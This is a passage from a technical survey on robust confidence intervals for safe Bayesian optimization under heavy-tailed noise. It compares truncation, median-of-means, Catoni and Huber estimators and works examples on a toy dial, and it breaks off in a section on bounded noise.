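Suppose the operator of the dial takes readings at x = 0, where the true margin is 1. The norm bound B = 2 implies that |f(0)| is at most 2, and the noise has standard deviation 0.1, so v = 2² + 0.1² = 4.01 is a valid choice. The truncation level then rises from 2.0 in round 1 to 3.4 in round 8. If a glitch makes one of the first eight readings 6 and the other seven are 1, the plain average is 1.625. TGP-UCB sets the 6 to zero and gets 0.875, which is much closer to the true margin. From round 81 on, the level is above 6, so TGP-UCB would keep the same glitch, but it would be only one of at least 81 readings.

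### Why the truncated readings fit the old proof

Let ŷ_t be the truncated reading. Its error splits into two parts:

ŷ_t − f(x_t) = (ŷ_t − E[ŷ_t | past]) + (E[ŷ_t | past] − f(x_t)).

The first part is the scatter. It has mean zero and its size never exceeds 2b_t, so it is sub-Gaussian with scale 2b_t, whatever the original noise looked like. The martingale argument therefore applies to it without change, including for actions chosen from past readings. (The constant is loose. A truncated reading lies between −b_t and b_t, and Hoeffding's lemma gives a scale of b_t for any variable confined to an interval of that length.)

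The second part is the bias, which is the negative of the mean contribution of the readings that TGP-UCB discarded. When |y_t| exceeds b_t, it is at most |y_t|^(1+α)/b_t^α, so the bias is at most v/b_t^α in magnitude. Biases do not average out, and in the worst case they all have the same sign. Chowdhury and Gopalan sum them over t rounds and find that they contribute at most √2·b_t to the noise term N_t.

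The exponent in b_t comes from balancing these two parts. The scatter contributes in proportion to b_t, and the biases in proportion to √t·v/b_t^α. Raising the truncation level b_t increases the first and reduces the second. They are equal when b_t^(1+α) = v√t, which gives the formula above.

### Truncating in feature space

The first algorithm is wasteful because it treats every truncated reading as if it routinely varied by 2b_t. With v = 4.01 and t = 10,000, the truncation level b_t is about 20, so the proof allows for variation of about 40, although the root mean square of a reading is at most about 2.

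The second algorithm, ATA-GP-UCB, uses the smaller number. It first approximates the kernel with m features, so that k(x, x′) is close to the dot product of the feature lists of x and x′. For the dial, this approximation is exact with m = 2, since 1 + x·x′ is the dot product of (1, x) and (1, x′). The algorithm then does the following in each round.

1. It computes m sets of weights on the readings so far, one for each direction in feature space. In each set the squared weights add up to at most 1.
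2. In each direction it multiplies every reading by its weight and sets the product to zero if its size exceeds b_t.
3. It adds up the remaining products in each direction and converts the m sums into an estimate of f.

The algorithm can therefore keep a reading in one direction and drop it in another. It also rechecks all past readings in every round, whereas TGP-UCB checks each reading once and never restores one it has dropped.

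The new level is b_t = (v/ln(2mT/δ))^(1/(1+α)) · t^((1−α)/(2(1+α))), where T is the planned number of rounds. If α = 1, it doesn't grow at all. After n readings at one position the weights are about 1/√n, so this corresponds to a cutoff on the raw readings that grows like √n instead of n^(1/4). The algorithm discards fewer readings, and it can afford to because the proof uses Bernstein's inequality, which depends mainly on the variance of the truncated products and only weakly on their largest possible size. The multiplier is

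β_{t+1} = B + 4√(m/λ) · v^(1/(1+α)) · (ln(2mT/δ))^(α/(1+α)) · t^((1−α)/(2(1+α))).

Since the number of features m enters through a square root, the method needs an accurate approximation with few features. Chowdhury and Gopalan use two such approximations, quadrature Fourier features and the Nyström method. Quadrature Fourier features are sines and cosines at fixed frequencies, and for the squared exponential kernel their error falls exponentially as features are added. The Nyström method builds features from a random selection of the measured actions and works for other kernels too. The more common random Fourier features are too crude, as their error falls only like 1/√m, and the proof would need on the order of T¹² of them.

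The proof for this algorithm has a gap. It fixes all the actions up to round t and then treats the earlier noise as independent of them, but the later actions depend on that noise. *Variance-aware robust reinforcement learning with linear function approximation under heavy-tailed rewards* (2023) makes this dependence explicit for linear reward functions by letting each action depend on all past observations in its problem definition. The argument still holds when measurements are planned in advance, as they are within one stage of the staged scheme described above. TGP-UCB avoids the problem because its truncation level depends only on the round number.

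### How quickly the intervals shrink

After n readings at a single action, the posterior standard deviation is about √(λ/n). Multiplying it by β_t gives the confidence interval's half-width, which shrinks like n^(−α/(2(1+α))) for TGP-UCB and n^(−α/(1+α)) for ATA-GP-UCB, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| α | TGP-UCB | ATA-GP-UCB | Extra readings to halve the half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (finite variance) | n^(−1/4) | n^(−1/2) | 16 times as many, against 4 |
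| 0.5 | n^(−1/6) | n^(−1/3) | 64 times as many, against 8 |
| 0.25 | n^(−1/10) | n^(−1/5) | 1,024 times as many, against 32 |

The TGP-UCB column applies when all readings are taken at that one action. The truncation level b_t rises with the total number of rounds, so readings taken at other actions also widen the interval.

Heavy tails alone do not explain the slower rate. *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2025) restates a well-known guarantee for a truncated average of n independent readings of one quantity: with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most 4·v^(1/(1+α))·(ln(1/δ)/n)^(α/(1+α)). ATA-GP-UCB has the same rate. At α = 1, the rate and its logarithmic dependence on δ also match those for sub-Gaussian noise.

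### Regret and the lower bound

The regret bounds differ in the same way. For the squared exponential kernel, the regret over T rounds is at most of order T^((2+α)/(2(1+α))) for TGP-UCB and T^(1/(1+α)) for ATA-GP-UCB, up to logarithmic factors. With finite variance (α = 1), these are T^(3/4) and √T. The TGP-UCB bound stays at T^(3/4) even when the noise is sub-Gaussian, where ordinary GP-UCB achieves √T.

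Chowdhury and Gopalan also prove that no algorithm can guarantee less than order T^(1/(1+α)) for this kernel, so the second bound is nearly optimal if its proof can be repaired. For Matérn kernels, the bound for ATA-GP-UCB is far from the corresponding lower limit and often says nothing. With smoothness ν = 2.5 and one-dimensional actions, it grows more slowly than T only if α exceeds 0.4. With two-dimensional actions, it never does. (Later algorithms improve on this.)

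Chowdhury and Gopalan's lower bound is on regret, which is not what a safe algorithm has to control, but the noise they construct for it is instructive. Almost every reading is exactly zero, so all the information about f(x) is in the rare exceptions, which are very large, have the sign of f(x), and occur just often enough for the average to be f(x).

The same construction limits how narrow any safety interval can be. Take α = 1 and v = 4, and suppose that each reading of an action is −10 with probability 0.04 and zero otherwise, so f(x) = −0.4. Until the first −10 appears, the action looks identical to one with f(x) = 0 and no noise. The chance of seeing only zeros in n readings is 0.96^n, which first falls below 5 percent at n = 74. So no method that relies only on this moment bound can guarantee a half-width below 0.2 with 95 percent confidence from fewer than 74 readings. For general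 α, the same reasoning shows that the half-width can shrink no faster than n^(−α/(1+α)).

The table shows what each bound requires for a half-width of 0.2 at x = 0 on the dial, with δ = 0.05. The truncation rows use v = 4.01, and the rows for the two algorithms use λ = 1.

| Bound | Readings needed |
|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian noise of scale 0.1, all actions and rounds | 8 |
| Best conceivable with the moment bound alone | at least 74 |
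| Truncated average, one action and one fixed n | 4,800 |
| ATA-GP-UCB, all actions and rounds, readings planned in advance | 54,000 |
| TGP-UCB, all actions and rounds | 560 million |

After eight readings, the TGP-UCB half-width is 10.3. If the gauge is working normally, none of those readings comes near the truncation level, so truncation does not change the estimate. The interval is fifty times as wide only because the guarantee has to cover extreme noise, even though none occurred in these readings.

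### Experiments

Chowdhury and Gopalan compared their algorithms on five problems by average regret per round. For each problem, they chose truncation levels and multipliers of the order the theory recommends, not the exact values.

Three of the problems were synthetic. Each had 100 possible actions between 0 and 1 and was run 20 times for 20,000 rounds, with a new random function for each run. In the first, the function came from a squared exponential kernel and the noise from a Student's t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which has a variance of 3 but much heavier tails than a normal distribution. In the second, the readings themselves followed a Pareto distribution, a power law, with mean f(x) and infinite variance. Here the algorithms used α = 0.9. The third combined Student's t noise with a Matérn kernel.

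The other two used recorded data. The first was a search for the stock with the highest average price among 29, using closing prices from January 2016 to April 2019. The second was a search for the brightest of 41 light sensors in an office building at Carnegie Mellon University. A statistical test rejected a normal distribution for both the prices and the readings.

ATA-GP-UCB had lower regret than TGP-UCB in all five problems, and the Nyström version did at least as well as the Fourier version wherever both could run. This agrees with the theory. However, Chowdhury and Gopalan left out ordinary GP-UCB, on the grounds that the sub-Gaussian scale R is infinite for heavy-tailed noise, so the results don't show whether truncating is better than not truncating. Chowdhury and Gopalan also don't report how often the intervals contained f. In the synthetic problems, they set B to the largest value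 of |f|, which can be well below the RKHS norm, so the guarantee would not have applied even with exact multipliers.

A sixth test did include ordinary GP-UCB. The function f took values between 0 and 1, and measurements were exact except at one randomly chosen action, where the noise was +10 or −10 with equal chance. Results were averaged over 50 repetitions. After 10,000 rounds with multiplier ln t, the ordinary estimate was poor. With measurements above t^(1/4) set to zero, the estimate was almost exact and the interval contained f at every action.

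This demonstration is weaker than it looks. Noise of ±10 is bounded, hence sub-Gaussian with R = 10, so the ordinary algorithm would have had valid intervals with a multiplier based on that scale. The theorem for TGP-UCB did not apply, because the truncation level corresponds to v = 1 and the mean square of a reading at the noisy action is about 100. The truncation level, t^(1/4), reaches 10 only in the last round, so the algorithm set nearly every reading at that action to zero. It succeeded because zero happened to be close to the true value and the neighbouring readings were exact.

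### What carries over to safe exploration

An algorithm can have low regret and still commit many safety violations. SafeOpt can instead use the TGP-UCB interval, which holds for all actions and rounds at once with probability at least 1 − δ when actions are chosen from past readings. This is premise 3 of the safety proof. An operator could therefore put the truncated estimate and the larger multiplier into SafeOpt, and the three inequalities that prove every certified action is safe would hold unchanged.

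The ATA-GP-UCB interval is less ready for use. Besides the gap in its proof, it has a term for the kernel approximation error that Chowdhury and Gopalan give only up to an unspecified constant. That is enough for a regret bound, where the term only has to become negligible, but a safety test needs the constant's value to compute the interval.

### A moment bound on the readings

The first difficulty comes from the definition of v. Someone who knows the noise but not f can't compute a moment of f(x) + ε without a limit on f(x). Chowdhury and Gopalan mention this in a footnote, and Teutsch and colleagues count the limit as additional knowledge the method requires.

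For SafeOpt it is not really a new assumption, because the norm bound already implies that |f(x)| is at most B·√k(x, x). The trouble is that this limit may be far larger than the noise. *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2021) also notes that the interval of a truncated mean can be large when the mean rewards are large. On the dial, 4.00 of the 4.01 in v comes from f and 0.01 from the noise. In the control test of Teutsch and colleagues, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.014, but the level b_t started at 2.01 because they assumed |f| < 2. This goes a long way towards explaining why the 2019 bound did so badly there. (Their norm bound of 1 would have justified |f| ≤ 1 and halved the level.)

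As a result, truncation can require more readings than a plain average. To get a half-width of 0.2 in the first stage of the five-stage plan, with δ = 0.0002 for that interval, the plain average needs 1,250 readings by Chebyshev's inequality, while the truncated average needs about 13,700. Truncation requires fewer readings only when δ is very small. At δ = 10⁻⁸, the level that a union bound over 100,000 action-round pairs requires, the plain average needs 25 million readings and the truncated average needs 30,000.

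A simple remedy is to subtract a reference value before truncating and add it back afterwards. If the operator knows in advance that f(0) is between 0.5 and 1.5, subtracting 1 reduces v from 4.01 to 0.26, and the truncated average in the first stage then needs about 890 readings instead of 13,700. Subtracting a reference helps even more with a pressure gauge that reads around 100, where v is otherwise at least 10,000. The operator has to choose the reference before taking the readings it applies to, using either prior knowledge or a separate earlier batch.

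### Where zero lies

The second difficulty is specific to safety. Replacing an extreme reading with zero is harmless in a search for the highest reward, but in safe exploration it matters whether zero lies above or below the threshold h.

If h = 0, as on the dial, a disastrous reading becomes a reading exactly at the threshold. If h = −5, it becomes evidence that the action is safe by a margin of 5. If h = 5, every discarded reading, even a very good one, counts as evidence of danger. This is safe but slows exploration.

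None of this invalidates the guarantee as long as v is correct, since the multiplier covers the bias in either direction. But the guarantee can fail if v is too small. Suppose that at x = 0.8, where the true margin is 0.2, the machine works well in 95 percent of runs, giving a reading of 1, and fails badly in the other 5 percent, giving −15. The average is 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.2, which matches the true margin, but the mean square is 12.2, about three times the 4.01 that the operator assumed. With v = 4.01, the truncation level stays below 15 for about the first 3,100 rounds. During those rounds every −15 becomes a zero, so the truncated average is about 0.95 instead of 0.2.

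If the operator uses a practical half-width of 0.2 after 100 readings, the lower bound is 0.75. With the slope limit of 2, this certifies positions up to 1.17 as safe, although those beyond 1 are unsafe. The plain average would be around 0.2, which leaves no room to expand. The full TGP-UCB multiplier would make the interval too wide to certify anything, but that gives the operator a strong motive to use a smaller one.

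Truncation also hides the evidence that v is wrong, unless someone counts the discarded readings. Under the moment bound, the chance that a reading exceeds b_t is at most v/b_t^(1+α) = 1/√t, so the expected number of discarded readings in T rounds is at most 2√T. A much larger count suggests that v is too small. The check is not very sensitive, though. In the example, about 5 of the first 100 readings exceed b_t, while the bound is 20.

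Subtracting a reference value at or below h before truncating ensures that no discarded reading counts in favour of safety, although a very low reading still counts as less bad than it was. For plain averages, the operator can do better by capping high readings at b and leaving even the lowest ones unchanged, because SafeOpt's safety depends only on the lower bound. Capping can only lower the average, so the lower bound needs no allowance for bias, and a one-sided form of Bernstein's inequality limits the chance that the capped average is too high. This doesn't transfer directly to kernel regression, where a reading can have a negative weight, so a very low reading can raise the estimate elsewhere.

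### A tighter truncation bound

Teutsch and colleagues combine the truncation of TGP-UCB with their method of splitting the error. The estimate and the level b_t are the same as before, and the half-width is

B·σ̃_t(x) + (2√(2 ln(4π_t Z/δ)) + √(1+α))·b_t·‖w(x)‖ + a grid term.

The first term inside the bracket covers the scatter and the second covers the bias. The grid size Z appears only inside a logarithm, so this bound does not grow as sharply as their variance-only bound. As with their other bounds, the improvement is mainly at actions far from the data. With eight readings at x = 0 on the dial, δ = 0.05, λ = 1 and a grid of a million points, the half-width at x = 2 is 20, compared with 63 for TGP-UCB. At x = 0 it is 16, which is wider than TGP-UCB's 10.

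In their control test, the total uncertainty region was smaller than with the 2019 bound at every stage. But it stopped shrinking as data came in and stayed more than ten times as large as with the bound tailored to sub-exponential noise. With more than 50 data points, the controller could no longer find any certified input. The factor b_t remains, so the half-width at a repeatedly measured action shrinks at the slow TGP-UCB rate.

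The bound allows α to be larger than 1, which helps if the user knows higher moments of the readings. With a known fourth moment (α = 3), the truncation level grows like t^(1/8) and the half-width shrinks like n^(−3/8), so halving the half-width takes about 6 times as many readings instead of 16. Log-normal noise would qualify because its fourth moment is finite. The bias argument in the 2019 proof also works for these values of α, with √(1+α) in place of √2, so TGP-UCB could use them too.

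Teutsch and colleagues again treat the measured actions as fixed, so their proof does not cover the way SafeOpt chooses its actions. Of the truncation bounds described here, only the original TGP-UCB interval has a proof that does, but that interval has the slow rate.

### Whether anyone has tried it

In December 2025, Tokmak and colleagues reviewed methods for heavy-tailed noise, including Chowdhury and Gopalan's, and reported that these methods ignore constraints and that nobody had applied them to safe Bayesian optimization. Their own algorithm, a version of SafeOpt for heavy-tailed noise, uses samples from a known noise distribution to bound the size of the noise and does not truncate measurements.

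The control test by Teutsch and colleagues, from May 2026, comes closer, since it uses truncation bounds to decide which inputs are safe. But it does not grow a safe set from a seed as SafeOpt does, so for now we can only calculate how SafeOpt would perform with truncated readings. For the dial, the calculation gives a half-width of 10.3 after eight readings, and the operator never leaves the starting position.

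## Heavy-tailed noise: medians of group averages and other robust estimates

Unlike truncation, the median-of-means estimator does not need a bound on f to decide which readings count as extreme. It splits the n readings of an action into k groups of equal size, averages each group, and takes the median of the k averages. An extreme reading distorts only its own group's average, so the median stays close to the true value as long as fewer than half of the averages are distorted.

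Suppose the operator of the dial takes nine readings at x = 0, where the true margin is 1, and splits them into three groups:

- 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, with average 1.0
- 0.9, 6.0 and 1.2, with average 2.7
- 1.2, 1.0 and 1.1, with average 1.1

The median of the averages is 1.1, while the plain average of all nine readings is 1.6. If the glitch had been 600 instead of 6, the plain average would have been 67.6 and the median of means would still have been 1.1.

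### The guarantee

Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, prove the guarantee in a few lines. Let τ be the standard deviation of the noise and m = n/k the group size. A group average has standard deviation τ/√m, so by Chebyshev's inequality it lies within 2τ/√m of f(x) with probability at least 3/4. The median can be further away than that only if at least half of the groups are. Since the groups are independent, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of this to exp(−k/8). With k = 8 ln(1/δ), rounded up, the chance is at most δ, and the error is at most

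τ·√(32 ln(1/δ)/n).

Chebyshev's inequality gives a very loose bound when δ is small, but the proof uses it only at a failure probability of 1/4. Taking the median then combines many moderately reliable averages into one very reliable estimate. The dependence on δ is logarithmic, as for sub-Gaussian noise, even though the proof assumes only a finite variance.

No estimator can do much better than the median of means. Lugosi and Mendelson show that for any estimator, some distribution with standard deviation τ makes the error exceed τ·√(ln(1/δ)/n) with probability at least δ, unless δ is extremely small relative to n. The median of means is within a factor of √32, or about 5.7, of this limit.

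The first stage of the five-stage plan requires a half-width of 0.2 with δ = 0.0002. The formula gives 69 readings for this stage, compared with 1,250 for the plain average. The group size is then one, so the estimate is the median of the readings. This works because the noise is small compared with the required half-width. In general, the mean and median of a skewed distribution differ, and the groups must be large enough to make that difference harmless.

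When the variance is infinite but the mean of |ε|^(1+α) is at most v, the error is at most 8·(12·v^(1/α)·ln(1/δ)/n)^(α/(1+α)). A truncated average has the same rate, and *Data-Driven Upper Confidence Bounds with Near-Optimal Regret for Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2024) restates the result that this rate is optimal up to a constant. However, v now bounds the moment of the noise rather than that of the readings, so on the dial with α = 1 it is 0.01 instead of 4.01.

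The operator must fix δ before computing the estimate, because δ determines the number of groups. Lugosi and Mendelson prove that other estimators can't avoid this restriction, since with only a finite variance, no single estimator has sub-Gaussian accuracy over a wide range of δ. A small δ also sets a minimum number of readings, because there can't be more groups than readings. At δ = 10⁻⁸, the level from the earlier union bound, the guarantee requires 148 groups, so it gives no interval for an action with fewer than 148 readings.

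### Bandit algorithms

*Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012) introduced these estimators to bandit problems, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards. Its Robust UCB algorithm picks the action with the highest upper confidence bound, as usual, but computes the bound from a truncated average, a median of means or Catoni's estimator (described below). When the noise has finite variance, the algorithm's regret is of the same order as under sub-Gaussian noise.

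They write that the median of means requires no known bound on the moments, which is true of the estimate because it needs only the readings and the number of groups. But the upper confidence bound depends on v, as would any lower bound used to certify an action as safe.

Robust UCB treats every action separately, so it learns nothing about an action it has not tried. Later algorithms combine medians with regression to carry information between actions. Group averages are hard to use with regression because readings at different actions have different means. The usual solution is to take each chosen action r times and keep the r readings separate.

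*Nearly Optimal Regret for Stochastic Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Payoffs* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes how this idea developed for rewards that are linear in d known features. Medina and Yang (2016) reduced the r readings of each round to a single robust value and fitted one regression to those values. With finite variance, their regret grew like T^(3/4). Shao and colleagues (2018) instead fitted r regressions, one to the first reading from every round, one to the second, and so on. They then chose the regression with the smallest median distance to the others, which lowered the regret to order d·√T.

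Xue and colleagues also fit r regressions, but their estimate at each action x is the median of the r predictions at x. They do this because a fit may be accurate for one action and poor for another, and taking the median separately at each action avoids relying on one fit for all actions. With a finite number of actions, this improves the regret from order d·√T to √(dT).

Their interval shows where the cost of heavy tails has gone. With K actions, T rounds and finite variance v, the multiplier is √(12v) + 1, which doesn't depend on δ or on the number of rounds. The confidence comes from the number of repeats, r = 8 ln(2KT ln T/δ). (If the variance is infinite, the multiplier grows like t^((1−α)/(2(1+α))), as it does for ATA-GP-UCB.)

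### A median of kernel regressions

Teutsch and colleagues mention medians of means as an alternative for heavy-tailed noise, but leave them out of scope. Combining Teutsch and colleagues' way of splitting the error with the repeated measurements used by Xue and colleagues gives a bound for kernel regression in a few steps.

Suppose the operator fixes a list of actions in advance, takes r readings at each, and fits r kernel regressions. All the regressions have the same weights w(x), because the weights depend only on the measured locations. So they all have the same noise-free error, which is at most B·σ̃(x). The noise part of each prediction has a standard deviation of at most τ·‖w(x)‖ and is independent of the others. By Chebyshev's inequality, each prediction is within

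B·σ̃(x) + 2τ·‖w(x)‖

of f(x) with probability at least 3/4. The median of the predictions is therefore within this distance with probability at least 1 − exp(−r/8).

For the union bound over 100,000 pairs, this replaces the variance-only factor of 10,000 with a factor of 2, but requires r = 148 repeats. On the dial, with λ = 0.01, 148 readings at x = 0 give a half-width of 0.22 there.

This bound, like the other fixed-action bounds, fails if the algorithm uses the readings to choose its actions, because the r predictions are then no longer independent. Xue and colleagues face the same restriction and handle it with a master algorithm that sorts the rounds into sets within which the readings are independent. In safe exploration, the staged scheme described earlier serves the same purpose.

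### Random designs instead of repetition

In *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Tajdini, Scarlett and Jamieson avoid repeating each action by choosing actions at random. They first fix a design, which is a probability distribution over actions, and then draw every action from it independently. For any target action a, they convert each reading y at a drawn action x into the number

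z = aᵀA⁻¹x·y, where A is the average of xxᵀ over the design.

Here x and a are the feature vectors of the two actions. The mean of z is exactly f(a), so readings taken at many different actions become independent draws with that mean, and any robust mean estimator will work on them.

The dial has features 1 and x. Suppose the design picks positions 0 and 0.4 with equal probability and the target is 0.6. The formula multiplies every reading at 0 by −1 and every reading at 0.4 by 3. With a perfect gauge the readings would be 1 and 0.6, so z would be −1 or 1.8. Its average is 0.4, the true margin at 0.6.

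Even with a perfect gauge, z has a standard deviation of 1.4, because it depends on which position the design draws. The noise of the real gauge would add hardly anything. This variation from the random draw is the method's drawback, and it is why Tajdini and colleagues have to assume that |f| is at most 1. They bound the moment of the noise by v, but the estimate's error depends on the moment of z, and z includes f.

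Their procedure applies a robust mean estimate to z separately for each action, and then fits the linear function whose largest disagreement with these estimates is smallest. For Z actions, the error is at most

32·((1 + v)·M)^(1/(1+α))·(ln(Z/δ)/n)^(α/(1+α))

at all of them at once, plus a bias term if A needs regularization. M is the mean of |aᵀA⁻¹x|^(1+α) for the worst target action, plus an allowance for regularization. The constant 32 is for truncated averages, which Tajdini and colleagues use for simplicity.

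Their algorithm, MED-PE, runs in phases:

1. It chooses the design with the smallest M for the actions still under consideration.
2. It draws enough readings from that design to estimate f to within 2^(−ℓ) in phase ℓ (apart from the bias), and fits the function.
3. It eliminates every action whose estimate is more than 4·2^(−ℓ) below the best one.

Each phase needs four times as many readings as the one before if the variance is finite, and eight times as many if α = 0.5. The design stays fixed within a phase, so the readings don't influence which actions the algorithm takes in that phase.

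### What was already known about the best possible regret

Tajdini and colleagues also found that other researchers had misread a lower bound. Shao and colleagues had proved that regret of order d·T^(1/(1+α)) is unavoidable, which appeared to match the best algorithms. But in their construction the moment of the rewards grows in proportion to d. If the moment stays constant, the same construction gives only d^(α/(1+α))·T^(1/(1+α)), the known limit for d unrelated actions. The theorem is correct, and Shao and colleagues note the growing moment in their appendix, but four later papers, including one by Xue and colleagues, treated the question of whether the best algorithms are optimal as settled.

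When the moment is constant, Tajdini and colleagues tighten both the lower and upper bounds on regret. For α = 0.5, the best previous upper bound was of order d·T^(2/3). MED-PE improves this to d^(5/6)·T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can guarantee regret below order d^(2/3)·T^(2/3). With finite variance, both bounds are d·√T.

For kernels, the algorithm improves most on Chowdhury and Gopalan's results when the kernel is a Matérn kernel. The regret is of order T raised to the power

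1 − (α/(1+α))·(2ν/(2ν + d)),

where ν is the smoothness and d is now the dimension of the actions. This exponent is below 1 for every α above 0. With ν = 2.5, two-dimensional actions and α = 0.5, it is 0.76, whereas the bound for ATA-GP-UCB grew faster than T for every α. The lower limit in this case is 0.74. With finite variance, the exponent matches the best possible one for sub-Gaussian noise.

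Tajdini and colleagues ran one small experiment, with 100,000 rounds, 2d actions, and noise from a Pareto distribution with infinite variance. From d = 40 upward, MED-PE's regret was similar to or lower than that of an earlier truncation-based algorithm, and its advantage grew with d. They averaged the results over only 10 runs and called the experiment a proof of concept.

### Catoni, Huber and symmetric noise

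Catoni's estimator reduces the influence of extreme readings gradually. The plain average is the number c for which the differences y_i − c add up to zero. Catoni's estimate is the c for which the transformed differences ψ(s·(y_i − c)) add up to zero, where ψ(z) = ln(1 + z + z²/2) for z ≥ 0, ψ(−z) = −ψ(z), and the scale s depends on n, δ and the variance. Small differences count almost in full, but the influence of a large one grows only logarithmically.

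For the nine readings above, with τ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, Catoni's estimate is about 1.22, so the glitch still has some effect. But the guarantee is tighter than for the median of means. Once n is well above 2 ln(1/δ), the constant is √2, the best possible, instead of √32. In the first stage of the dial plan, this reduces the 69 readings to 24. Bubeck and colleagues point out that the result requires a known bound on the variance, so it doesn't cover infinite variance, and that the algorithm has to store every reading.

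*Catoni Contextual Bandits are Robust to Heavy-tailed Rewards* (2025) extends Catoni's estimator to regression and doesn't require repeated actions. Its algorithm, Catoni-OFUL, keeps a set of functions compatible with the data and uses the estimator to compare how well two functions fit. SafeOpt could use the lowest value of f(x) in such a set as its lower bound. However, fitting the function requires solving a saddle-point problem, which is much harder than ordinary kernel regression.

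Huber regression penalizes small errors by their square and large errors only in proportion to their size. Like truncation, this limits the effect of a wild reading, but the cutoff applies to the reading's distance from the fitted function rather than from zero, so it doesn't matter whether zero lies above or below the safety threshold. Tajdini and colleagues list four Huber-based algorithms for linear rewards. One of them, from the work on variance-aware reinforcement learning mentioned earlier, lets each action depend on all past observations, as SafeOpt requires. These algorithms assume a finite list of features. That suits the dial, which has two, but a squared exponential kernel would need an approximation first.

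If the noise is symmetric around zero, it does not need a finite mean. *Breaking the Moments Condition Barrier* (2021) reverses the order of the median of means by taking the median of each small group and then averaging the medians. Each group median is centred on f(x) and has much lighter tails than a single reading, because the median of five readings, for example, exceeds a high level only if at least three of them do. For Cauchy noise, which has no mean, a single reading exceeds u with probability of order 1/u, so the median of five does so with probability of order 1/u³ and has finite variance. The error then shrinks at a rate close to 1/√n, faster than any method can guarantee from a moment bound with α < 1 alone.

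| Method | What the user must know | Must one action be repeated? |
|---|---|---|
| Median of means | a bound on a moment of the noise | yes |
| Median of regressions | the same, and the norm bound B | yes, r times for every measured action |
| Random design with a robust mean | a bound on a moment of the noise, and a limit on the size of f | no, but the design must stay fixed within a phase |
| Catoni's estimator | a bound on the variance | yes, except in Catoni-OFUL |
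| Huber regression | a bound on a moment of the noise in each reading | no |
| Mean of medians | that the noise is symmetric, and roughly how heavy its tails are | yes |

### Using these methods safely

None of these bandit algorithms is safe without modification. Robust UCB gives an infinite upper bound to any action it has not tried, so it tries every action. MED-PE starts with every action as a candidate. For the dial with a stop at x = 2 and finite variance, MED-PE's best design takes half of the readings at 0 and half at 2, where the true margin is −1.

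The estimates themselves are easier to adapt. Repeating a certified action takes time and causes wear, but it adds no risk, because the safety limit applies to f(x), which is the same each time. If the limit applied to the noisy value, as Stenger and colleagues define it, each repeat could violate it. The repeats also have to be independent, and they may not be if a patient gets used to the stimulation or a motor warms up.

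An operator could also restrict the design of MED-PE to certified actions. With finite variance, M is then at most the number of features for targets within the certified set, and SafeOpt needs only those targets if it relies on the slope limit to expand. M increases outside the set. For example, a design on the positions 0 and 0.4 gives an M of 2 at both positions, 5 at 0.6 and 17 at 1. The elimination rule would also need to change, since an action with a low reward may be the one that lets the safe set expand.

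For the dial, it is better to repeat readings at one position. With the same median-of-means guarantee, estimating the margin at 0.4 to within 0.2 takes 69 readings at 0.4 but about 2,600 with the two-position design, again because that design chooses positions at random. A random design makes more sense when a few features describe many actions and every action needs an estimate.

A median can hide rare failures, just as truncation can. In the earlier example at x = 0.8, where 5 percent of the readings are −15 and the rest are 1, the true standard deviation is about 3.5. An operator who assumes τ = 0.1 takes the median of 69 readings, gets 1 instead of the true mean of 0.2, and certifies positions up to 1.2.

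The operator should therefore look at the readings that the median ignores. If τ were 0.1, the chance that any of the 69 readings would be as low as −15 would be at most about 0.3 percent, by Chebyshev's inequality. The mean of medians is the riskiest choice in this respect, because rare failures produce skewed noise, which violates its main assumption.

### Related work on regression and system identification

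The closest recent use of medians in control is for system identification, which estimates a dynamical system's equations from its inputs and outputs. Kanakeri and Mitra (2025), in *Boosting-Enabled Robust System Identification of Partially Observed LTI Systems Under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, study linear systems whose internal state the user can't observe directly. They run the system many times from the same starting state, divide the runs into 32 ln(1/δ) groups, and fit ordinary least squares to each group. The final estimate is the geometric median of the fits, the point with the smallest total distance to them. Its error shrinks like √(ln(1/δ)/N) for N runs, assuming only that the noise has finite variance.

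Their earlier result, in *Outlier-Robust Linear System Identification Under Heavy-tailed Noise* (2025), applies to systems with a fully observed state and requires the noise to have four finite moments. In both cases the error bound is larger than the one for Gaussian noise by a factor that depends on the size of the system.

Restarting the system serves the same purpose here as repeating an action. But Kanakeri and Mitra excite the system with random inputs, which may themselves be heavy-tailed, and an operator with a safety limit couldn't allow such inputs. Their bound also contains unspecified constants, so it shows how the error scales but doesn't give a number to compare with a threshold.

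Ordinary kernel regression may also be less fragile than the worst cases suggest. *Regularized least squares learning with heavy-tailed noise is minimax optimal* (2025) analyses it for noise with at least three finite moments, using inequalities sharper than Markov's. However, the result concerns the average squared error over randomly drawn inputs, whereas SafeOpt needs a bound at each action it certifies. The average error can be small even when the error at one action is large.

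## Noise with a known hard limit

"Bounded noise" can refer to two different assumptions. Under the first, errors are random and independent, have mean zero, and never exceed a known limit E in size. Such noise is sub-Gaussian with R = E, so the standard intervals apply and shrink as readings accumulate. Under the second, the only requirement is that no error exceeds E in size. Errors may be the same in every reading, drift with the temperature, or depend on which action the algorithm picks, so averaging may not help at all.

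The same instrument can produce rounding errors that remain after averaging or ones that nearly cancel. Suppose a digital display rounds to the nearest 0.2, so its rounding error is at most 0.1. If the true value is 0.69, the display shows 0.6 every time, and a thousand readings average 0.6. If electrical noise shifts the signal by a few tenths before the display rounds it, the rounding errors vary and nearly cancel in the average.

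### The error floor

If the noise is arbitrary but never exceeds E in magnitude, a reading y shows only that f(x) lies between y − E and y + E. A safe algorithm relies on the lower end, which can be as low as f(x) − 2E because y may be E too low. If the gauge makes the same error each time, repeating the measurement gives the same interval, so its half-width E is an error floor that further readings cannot reduce.

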